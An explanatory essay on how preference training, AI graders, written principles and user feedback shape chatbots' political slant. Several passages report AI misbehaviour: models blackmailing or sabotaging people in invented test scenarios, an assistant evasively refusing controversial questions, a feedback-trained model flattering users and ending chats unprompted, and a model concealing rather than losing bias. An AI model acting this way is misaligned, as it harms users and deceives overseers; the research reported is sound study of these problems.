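With β = 0.1, dividing by β makes the gap ten times larger. The factor becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, about 57.7, so the optimal model gives A about 98 percent of the time and the opening that 40 percent of raters wanted about 2 percent of the time. An engineer has changed only β, and the raters, their guidelines and the reward model are the same as before.

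The result also depends on the starting model. The table shows how often the optimal model gives A rather than B when 60 percent of raters prefer A.

| Share of A in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

With InstructGPT's weight of 0.02 and even starting odds, the formula gives odds of more than 600 million to one in favour of A. Real training stops well before this optimum, so the number shows which way training pushes but doesn't describe how InstructGPT behaved.

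### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for π₁ can be turned around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The developer can then put the language model itself into the loss where the reward model used to be:

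Loss(π) = − average of log σ(β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer collects raters' comparisons as usual, then trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

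In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation, though some later researchers have found it weaker. The choice of method matters less for the model's politics than one might expect, because DPO aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, DPO also leads to a model that gives A 98 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

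Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes an audit a little harder. With a separate reward model, a company can score a pro-life and a pro-choice essay of similar quality and compare the results. A company that uses DPO has to calculate the reward from the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to each essay. Outsiders usually have access to neither the reward model nor the probabilities.

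### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can exaggerate a majority among raters even if the reward model captures their preferences perfectly. If a developer maximises the reward with no KL penalty, a 51 to 49 split among raters is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the model reproduces the raters' split only if the penalty's weight, β, equals 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, but real starting models favour some answers over others.

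They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model almost never gives one of the answers. If π₀(B | x) is zero, then π₁(B | x) is zero too, however much the raters like B. In the 60/40 example, by contrast, the starting model was even-handed and a low β exaggerated the majority. Raising β reduces that exaggeration but keeps more of whatever lean the starting model had, so a change to β that eases one problem worsens the other.

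Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and calculated how likely the starting model was to give one rather than the other. These probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. A text's probability shrinks with every added word, so a starting model can assign very different probabilities to a short answer and a long one that make the same argument. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains part of the pattern. A political view can also be worded in thousands of ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to how often the model will express that view.

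They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x), and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40 in the model's answers, whatever the starting model was like. Alone, this bonus also encourages meaningless text, so they apply it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. By their measure, the mismatch between the model and the raters' estimated preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In some settings the answers also became much longer.

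Reproducing the raters' split is not always a good goal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the public believes, but should not repeat it in half its answers. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of a higher minimum wage, a chatbot could match them by arguing for it in 60 percent of conversations and against it in the rest. That would still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, which call for several perspectives within one answer. Matching makes more sense for choices the rules leave open, such as which of two fair openings to use.

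### Pooling raters who disagree

Raters can split 60/40 between A and B because each rater picks A six times out of ten, or because 60 percent always pick A and 40 percent always pick B. The Bradley-Terry model describes the first case, but it produces the same reward gap of 0.405 in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a reward model is trained on choices from different camps of raters. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's party loyalty is hidden context if the data record only the prompt, the answers and the choice. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of being chosen over another answer. The proof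 assumes that the data are unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose raters compare three drafts about the minimum wage: an argument for raising it, a draft that sets out both sides, and a refusal to discuss politics. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank the argument first, the two-sided draft second and the refusal last. The other 45 percent rank the two-sided draft first, the refusal second and the argument last. The argument wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the other drafts. The two-sided draft wins 45 percent of its comparisons with the argument and all of its comparisons with the refusal, an average of 72.5 percent, so it gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the argument.

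Many people would welcome that outcome, but the argument would have won by 55 to 45 if the developer had never included the refusal. The political answer the model learns can therefore depend on which drafts engineers show raters, even when the raters' opinions stay the same.

The raters in the majority could also put the argument first by lying. If they ranked the two-sided draft last, below the refusal, its average would drop to 45 percent and the argument would lead with 55. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive exists but do not claim that raters act on it. To lie successfully, raters would need a good idea of how everyone else was voting, and their employer might notice odd rankings.

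Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users find information about Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, slightly annoying, but a few badly need it. Each person's choice counts equally, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. The researchers also prove that comparisons alone do not contain enough information to recover the average benefit to users, so a better algorithm cannot reliably fix this.

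In politics it is less obvious that stronger preferences should count for more. Someone whose benefits depend on a policy may deserve more weight than someone with a passing opinion, but the people who care most also include the most committed partisans. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results do not cover politics. For an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020),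 OpenAI had surveyed 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. The make-up of such a small group can therefore change considerably between projects.

OpenAI screened candidates for contractor work by comparing their judgements with its researchers'. It compared which passages each group considered sensitive, using text that might provoke strong negative feelings, including political text, and how each group ranked answers. It set a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement for both. This tends to select people who judge as the researchers do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences as well as the raters'.

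Even after this selection, two raters agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, about 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on the judgements of four. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters they were trained on.

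These results suggest that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. They provide much less evidence about politics, because at most around 1 percent of the prompts asked for a moral judgement, and raters who agree about clear writing can still disagree about abortion.

Less is public about who rates answers now. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) bases its account mainly on the InstructGPT contractors and notes that OpenAI discloses few details. Companies also learn from the ratings that ordinary users give inside their products, and these users are a much larger and less controlled group.

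In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of its human raters, whom it calls AI tutors, according to press reports. Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025) says the cuts fell on generalists. The team had about 1,500 people before the layoffs, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, and xAI was still recruiting tutors who specialized in fields such as medicine and finance. Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* gives the advertised pay as $35 to $65 an hour.

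A doctor can judge better than a generalist whether an answer gets a drug dose right. The doctor also has relevant experience on whether the state should pay for the drug, but has professional interests in that question too. A team of specialists will probably be richer and better educated than the public. Nobody outside xAI can say whether this affected Grok's politics without knowing which raters stayed and what they rated.

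### Political choices in the guidelines

A company can keep the same raters and change what they reward by revising their guidelines. In 2025 the press reported on two sets of internal guidelines that contained political choices.

Business Insider investigated the instructions that xAI gave its tutors. Snoswell reports in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that the company told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that xAI also told reviewers to challenge the chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The same onboarding documents said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides have merit when they do not.

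That last instruction is close to OpenAI's warning against false neutrality, and on its own it favours neither side. The list of things to look out for favours conservatives because, as reported, it names only faults that they see in progressives. Someone who believes that chatbots start out leaning left can defend this as a correction, and Ceron and colleagues give the argument some support, having found a surplus of left-leaning documents in pretraining text. But raters who search for only one kind of slant will keep finding it after the model has reached the middle, so the guidelines would need a test for when to stop.

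xAI presents its approach as a pursuit of truth. Musk has said the company aims at truth "whether politically correct or not", and a spokesperson told Fox News that a later version, Grok 4.20, was the only "non-woke" AI in existence. These statements describe the company's general aims and don't address what the tutors were asked to do.

The other report, by Politico, compared two versions of the guidelines used by about 200 people at the Barcelona office of TransPerfect, a contractor that assesses answers for Apple's AI models. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan, among other subjects, to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave raters more detail on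 handling questions about Donald Trump, but did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

An Apple spokesperson said claims that the company had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it updates its topics regularly. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also denied the report and said that none of the more than 70 updates in a year had changed any policy. Neither of them denied the specific edits in their statements.

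MobileSyrup (2025) notes that the new guidelines arrived shortly after Trump returned to office, which fits a political explanation. AppleInsider considered them an ordinary update that others had twisted into a political conspiracy. With dozens of updates a year, some would have followed the inauguration in any case, and the edits do not show who asked for them or why.

It is also unclear how much these guidelines could change the model. The guidelines label vaccines as sensitive, which means raters should take more care with the subject, but they might then reward either a more accurate answer or a vaguer one. Apple said it trains its own models and uses outside contractors to evaluate them. If so, the scores from Barcelona may never be used to train a reward model, though Apple's engineers could still retrain a model that scored badly on a sensitive topic.

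### Methods that keep disagreement

Showing the same pair of answers to several raters is the simplest way to find out where they disagree. OpenAI recognised this in 2022 and suggested that when raters disagree, the average of their judgements might be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, it wrote, a developer might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that can detect disagreement even if nobody recorded who the raters were. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the model estimates an average reward m and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

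P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A draft that everyone finds mediocre and a draft that half the raters love and half hate may have the same m, but the second has a larger s.

They tested the idea on preference data in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, without telling the model which was which. From the text alone, the model could explain 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, a sign that something hidden was affecting the choices.

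The developer can then train the language model on a cautious score, taken from near the bottom of each answer's range. In tests using pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one about 25 percent of the time. With the cautious score, one version of the method did so about 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Without the cautious score, the same version made the error 32 percent of the time, more often than the ordinary model, so detecting disagreement is of little use unless the developer acts on it.

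Applied to politics, a cautious score would favour answers that no large group of raters strongly dislikes. This resembles Stray's standard of maximum equal approval, but the developer wouldn't have to name the sides in advance. Both could penalise a true statement that one camp hates. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness versus harmlessness, not left versus right, so it is not known whether it would work as well on political disagreement.

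Other methods predict each rater's judgement separately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several of them, including jury learning, which predicts a rating from the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic group. A developer could then decide whose predicted ratings count, for instance by giving conservatives and progressives equal weight regardless of how many of each it had hired.

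Companies seldom publish information about their raters' politics, but some research datasets include it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examines one called COMMUNITY, which records political stances along with demographics and education, and suggests using such details to detect conflicts between users' preferences. Age and nationality are poor substitutes for a person's politics, and they do not always help predict ratings in general. One earlier system in the paper's comparison outperformed models that used only the text, but demographic information did not improve its results.

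A company could also train models that take on the preferences of particular groups, instead of seeking a single compromise. OpenAI raised this idea for InstructGPT but doubted it would avoid the hard decisions. Someone would still have to choose which groups got a model, and a model that served one group could affect people outside it. For example, supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage could each have a chatbot that their side considered fair, but each chatbot could influence votes in elections that affect both sides.

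## Training on written principles with AI graders

Hiring raters from across the political spectrum is slow and expensive, and nobody can read tens of thousands of their judgements to work out what overall standard they imply. Developers therefore use an AI grader for some of the judging, which it does by comparing answers against a written principle. A company can then change a political rule by editing a sentence, though the effect still depends on how the grader interprets the new wording.

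### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic. The company's previous assistant often refused to answer controversial questions because human raters had rewarded evasive replies. The researchers wanted an assistant that would engage with such questions and explain its objections, and they wanted to train it without any human judgements about harm.

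The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They asked the model to criticise its answer using a written principle, for instance by pointing out anything harmful, racist or illegal, and then to rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, each time with a principle picked at random from a set of 16. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. They then trained a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

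In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to a prompt. An AI grader receives the conversation, one of the principles and the question of which answer fits it better, A or B. The researchers record the probability that the grader gives to each letter. If it gives A 0.45 and B 0.30, with the remainder going to other text, then A's share is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. This share, p, takes the place of a rater's choice in the reward model's loss:

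Loss(r) = − [p · log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) + (1 − p) · log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))]

The loss is smallest when the gap between the two rewards is ln(p/(1 − p)). When p = 0.6, the gap is 0.405, the same as for a 60/40 split among human raters.

Training reaches that gap in small steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − p, and the principle affects training only through p. If p is 0.6 and the reward model currently scores both answers equally, σ(0) is 0.5 and the slope is −0.1, so widening the gap in A's favour reduces the loss. Software then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Together these slopes are called the gradient, and training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

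When the grader reasoned step by step before choosing, it assigned its choice a probability near 100 percent, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting these labels to between 40 and 60 percent. This capped the target reward gap for any single comparison at 0.405, although a low β can still magnify a gap of that size.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People who compared the finished models found those trained with AI labels less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels alone. With too much training, the models became harsh or preachy. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model answered no and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory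 answers seemed to help.

None of this was about party politics, but people disagree along political lines about how to apply words like "racist". Some people think affirmative action is racist, and others think opposing it is. The principle doesn't settle that question, so the grader's answer comes from what it learned in its own training.

### Anthropic's political traits

Anthropic later used a variant of the method, called "character training", to shape Claude's personality, starting with Claude 3 (*Claude's Character*, 2024). Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. Claude generates messages that people might send on subjects relevant to a trait, writes several answers to each while shown the traits, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings. People don't rate the answers, but researchers check how each trait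 changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) quotes seven political traits that the company has used in training since early 2024. Under one, Claude tries to answer so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under others, it aims to avoid sharing its opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, to respect traditional values as well as progressive ones, and not to push people to challenge their own perspectives.

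To train the first of these, Claude might generate the message "Is it time to raise the minimum wage?" and three answers. One argues that workers have waited long enough and mentions job losses in its last line. Another explains how a raise would affect pay, gives a range of estimates for its effect on jobs, and describes why people weigh the two differently. The third declines to discuss politics. The grader would probably rank the second answer above the first, because a reader could easily guess the politics of the first. The reward model learns from many such rankings to give higher scores to answers like the second.

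Claude then answers new questions and the reward model scores the answers. Suppose four answers to a question about rent control score 2, 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 1. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the size of each update depends on how far the answer's score is from that average. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and has no direct effect on the other two. After many updates, Claude tends to give balanced answers even when its prompt doesn't mention the trait.

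The refusal in the minimum-wage example also reveals nothing about the model's politics, so on this trait alone it could rank as high as the balanced answer. Another of the seven traits, a willingness to discuss political issues, counts against refusing. The result depends on how the grader weighs the two traits, which outsiders cannot check. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the exact details of Anthropic's procedure are not public.

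The trait also concerns what a reader can detect, so a model can satisfy it either by losing a slant or by hiding it better. Anthropic raised a similar concern in 2024, writing that models pick up opinions during training and that teaching them to deny having any would make them look more objective than they are. It also rejected training a model to hold "middle" views, because centrism is a political position too. A defender of the trait could reply that a civil servant who keeps quiet about politics at work isn't deceiving anyone. They could also argue that a slant nobody can detect does little harm, but this argument is weak, because a reader may not notice which facts an answer left out and still be influenced by the omission.

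Researchers have also built an open version that needs no ranking. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, a capable model, GLM-4.5-Air, is given the traits in its prompt and writes answers. Direct preference optimization then trains another model to prefer these answers to ones written without the traits. This avoids relying on a grader's judgement but assumes that the answer written with the traits is always better.

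### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, an AI grader uses written principles to score examples. The model in training has to infer the rule from many of these examples, but doesn't have to learn the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that tries to teach the text of the principles directly. OpenAI applied it to its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

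OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt and has the model reason about the policy before answering. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor responses. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining responses, so the model has to reproduce the relevant rule from memory. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers.

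OpenAI's published account covers safety rules, such as refusing to help someone hide a crime from the police. If the company taught its objectivity rule the same way, a model asked about the minimum wage might recall the rule in its reasoning, note that the user hadn't asked for only one side, and plan an answer that gives both sides. An auditor could then read the reasoning as well as the answer. But a model that can quote a rule may still misapply it, and a rule to be objective is much easier to misapply than a ban on helping criminals.

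*On Deliberative Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the method has the model judge its own outputs and encourages it to avoid technical breaches of rules written in English. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes work by other researchers that separates these roles by having a stronger reasoning model teach a weaker one. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no single method can teach everything in its Model Spec, and that instruction-following, personality and safety often need different techniques.

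### Methods reported in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company said that Claude uses the text to write documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested some of these methods on a different problem, a tendency to blackmail or sabotage people in invented scenarios. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent.

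They got even better results from a much smaller set of conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant section of the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. The method is similar to the critique and revision of 2022, but it uses a long explanatory document instead of one-line principles.

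Anthropic also trains the model on documents about the constitution before teaching it to hold conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls this early training "alignment midtraining" and varies the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Kutasov and colleagues found documents better than chat examples for teaching a model what the constitution contains. They did not test political answers, but their results suggest that a few thousand balanced replies about abortion might teach less than replies that also explain why balance matters.

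### Political Consistency Training

Political Consistency Training (PCT), published in May 2026, uses AI graders to reduce "covert political bias", its term for slant in an answer that looks objective. The paper describes 38 techniques in seven categories. The examples here apply each category to the minimum wage.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Reporting estimates of lost jobs and omitting estimates of higher pay |
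| Framing and emphasis | Opening with one side's case and burying the other's in the middle |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing that employers "explain" and unions "claim" |
| Agency and causality | Crediting one party for job growth and blaming the world economy when jobs disappear |
| Sourcing and authority | Calling one economist "respected" and another "partisan" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a criticism of the raise by attacking executives' pay |
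| Epistemic double standards | Demanding rigorous studies from one side and accepting anecdotes from the other |

The researchers used a language model to pick about 500 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, each with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics. They turned these into 500 one-sided requests, such as asking how good or how bad stricter gun laws are, and 500 open requests that began "Tell me about". They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on these requests.

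For the one-sided requests, a grader scores each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 5. A refusal scores 1, which becomes a reward of −2. A 5 requires a clear case with specific evidence, a measured tone and some awareness of strong counterarguments, and earns a reward of +2. The model becomes consistent because it gets the same reward for helping either side, even though the grader never compares the two.

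For open requests, a sentiment grader compares the model's answer with two others written for the same prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin, and was instructed to make no false claims. The grader rates the new answer from 1 (as left-wing as the first) to 5 (as right-wing as the second). A score of 3 gives a reward of 4, a score of 2 or 4 gives 2, and a score of 1 or 5 gives 1. A separate score for substance stops the model from seeming balanced by saying almost nothing.

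The first two rows of the table come from the researchers' own test, which asks for praise and criticism of 50 matched pairs such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The other rows come from Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which was not part of the training.

| Measure | Before PCT | After PCT |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of sentiment | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Consistency of helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
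| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |
| Answers that raise opposing views | 39% | 43% |

The small trained model scored higher on even-handedness than GPT-5.5 (90 percent), Gemini 3.1 Pro (91 percent) and Grok 4.3 (53 percent). Its opinions also changed, although no grader scored them. In forced choices between American policy proposals, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Another language model simulated the politicians' answers, so the positions are approximate.

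The researchers report that PCT preserved the model's overall helpfulness. A system prompt did less well. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, consistency of sentiment rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but consistency of helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. Part of that drop occurred because the instructions and the helpfulness grader use different standards. The instructions require Claude to end a one-sided essay with opposing views, while the grader takes off points for discussing opposing views at length.

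PCT has so far dealt only with single answers, mostly about American politics. Tam suspects that a slant can also develop over a long conversation, and correcting that would need different training data.

### The grader's reading of "balanced"

The PCT sentiment grader gives its top mark for substance only to answers that reach a verdict, and it marks down those that list both sides and conclude that the debate continues. Under PCT, the two-sided answer on affirmative action that OpenAI approves would probably lose points for not reaching a verdict. The people who wrote each standard consider it neutral, but a model trained on one would answer differently from a model trained on the other.

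A grader can also add a slant that isn't in the written principles. If it treats a progressive phrase such as "undocumented immigrant" as neutral and a conservative one such as "illegal alien" as loaded, it will reward the first in thousands of comparisons. When Claude ranks its own answers, the grader and the model are likely to share blind spots. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar when they used Anthropic's reward model to select good examples for their blackmail experiments. It did worse than a simple filter, and they suspect that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper behaviour in those situations.

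The usual way to check an AI grader is to compare it with another. In tests of even-handedness, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 percent of individual judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the judgements don't depend on one company's model, but weaker evidence that they are fair. Models that learned from much the same text could make the same mistake, and some of the disagreement among people may reflect real political differences that are missing from the models' judgements.

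The PCT researchers repeated their main test with four graders from different companies, and their trained model came first each time. The order of the other models varied more. GPT-5.5 ranked first among six leading models when it was the grader and fourth under each of the other three, although the top scores were close. Claude Opus 4.7 came last even when it was the grader.

The researchers also checked which models could write the slanted comparison answers. Claude, Gemini and Grok produced clearly distinct left and right versions at least 94 percent of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so only 12 percent of the time. A weak right-wing version would shift the midpoint to the left, and the trained model would learn to treat that midpoint as balanced. The researchers acknowledge this risk and have not tested comparison answers written by people.

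Human audits can catch errors that graders share. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI checks the grader that measures compliance with its Model Spec. The grader receives the whole Spec and a short rubric for each of 596 prompts. People label sample answers as compliant or not, and researchers compare these labels with the verdicts the rubric produces. When the two differ, the researchers check the rubric, the grader's interpretation and the human label for mistakes. Guo and Wolfe say that the Spec should be enough in theory, but that adding rubrics makes the grading more accurate, so the grader did not always interpret the Spec as OpenAI intended.

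For political rules, the result of an audit depends on who labels the answers. If OpenAI's researchers do, they can check whether the grader applies "objective" as they would. To check whether its grades match what conservatives and progressives consider fair, the company would need labels from both groups, as in Stray's test of equal approval. This would add back some of the cost of human raters, but an audit needs only hundreds of labels, while training needs tens of thousands.

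### When the facts favour one side

One of the 50 pairs in the PCT test compares veganism with the carnivore diet, in which people eat only animal products. If asked for evidence that each diet is good, a model could accurately cite many large studies of plant-based eating but very few of the carnivore diet. A grader that looks for symmetry may mark this difference as bias. The model could avoid this by overstating the evidence for the carnivore diet or leaving out evidence for veganism, but either would make its answers less accurate.

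The list of bias techniques has the same problem. It includes both false balance and asymmetric skepticism (scrutinising one side's claims more than the other's). The grader has to judge how strong the evidence is to tell whether an answer commits one of these or properly avoids the other, but comparing the treatment of the two sides was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

PCT's developers reply that their method targets only the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings and does not change consensus positions. The ban on false claims in the comparison answers helps, because a midpoint between two accurate accounts should not contain a falsehood. But the midpoint may still give some facts too much weight. A left-leaning account of nuclear power could dwell on Chernobyl without a single false sentence, and the midpoint would then give accidents more space than the low death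 rate per unit of electricity justifies. A right-leaning account of the 2020 American election could likewise cause the midpoint to overemphasize minor irregularities.

A developer could first use a grader that checks accuracy against sources, then ask for symmetry only on the remaining questions. Someone would still have to decide which questions the accuracy check covers. The safety of nuclear power is mostly a factual question, but whether to build more of it also depends on cost and on how people feel about storing waste near their homes. The number of jobs that a $15 minimum wage would destroy is harder to classify, and a grader that treated one economist's forecast as the accurate answer would train the model to take a side.

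## How user feedback enters training

Raters and AI graders apply a company's written standards. Users, who haven't seen those standards, judge an answer by whether it gave them what they wanted. Their reactions cost the company almost nothing to collect, so developers have found several ways to learn from them.

### Thumbs and hearts

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beneath each answer, and the company stores each click with the conversation. Users rarely click these buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found ratings on about 0.6 percent of turns (about 200 of some 36,000) in a chat tool for software developers. Users of Meta's chatbot can also attach a heart to an answer, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of its messages.

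A single click doesn't compare two answers, so a developer can't put it straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta instead trained a model on a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to estimate the probability that a user would give one. The researchers then used this probability in reinforcement learning, alongside helpfulness and safety scores based on paid annotators' judgements. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart probability.

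With the larger weight on hearts, users gave 28 percent more of them in a live test. The model's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also began to end conversations for no reason, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. People often give a heart when they are about to leave, so farewells had received many hearts.

Users gave hearts most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who chats with the model for company therefore influences it more than someone who asks about tax policy and never reacts. Han and colleagues also found that their heart model gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. A warm answer that confirms a false rumour about an election could score higher than a correction.

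The design of feedback buttons also affects who responds. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 AI products and features that ask for feedback, and often found the buttons hard to locate and the wording unclear. People who look for the button probably have strong feelings about the answer. Like a rater's choice, a click doesn't record the user's reason.

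### Choices between two answers

A chatbot may also show two answers and ask the user to pick one. The developer can train a reward model on these choices, just as it can on comparisons by paid raters. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote between two answers, usually from different models.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who make such choices prefer answers that agree with them. An AI grader scored how far each answer validated the user's claims. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

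| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, which counts against the idea that people simply reward flattery. But Arena visitors favoured agreement much more strongly on contested moral claims, the category closest to politics. They judged replies to their own questions, while the Community Alignment annotators took part in a project designed to study diverse values. Visitors to a site for comparing AI models are also unlikely to resemble the general public, so a developer that trains on their votes probably gives extra weight to the preferences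 of people with an unusual interest in AI.

### A/B tests and retention

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they react. The company usually uses the result to choose which finished model to release, not to score single answers. Meta's test covered at least a million prompts per version. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a million prompts would yield about 1,000 hearts for the old model and 1,280 for the most heavily trained one, so a few hundred clicks can separate two versions. Because Meta counted prompts rather than people, someone who sent 200 messages counted 200 times as much as someone who sent one.

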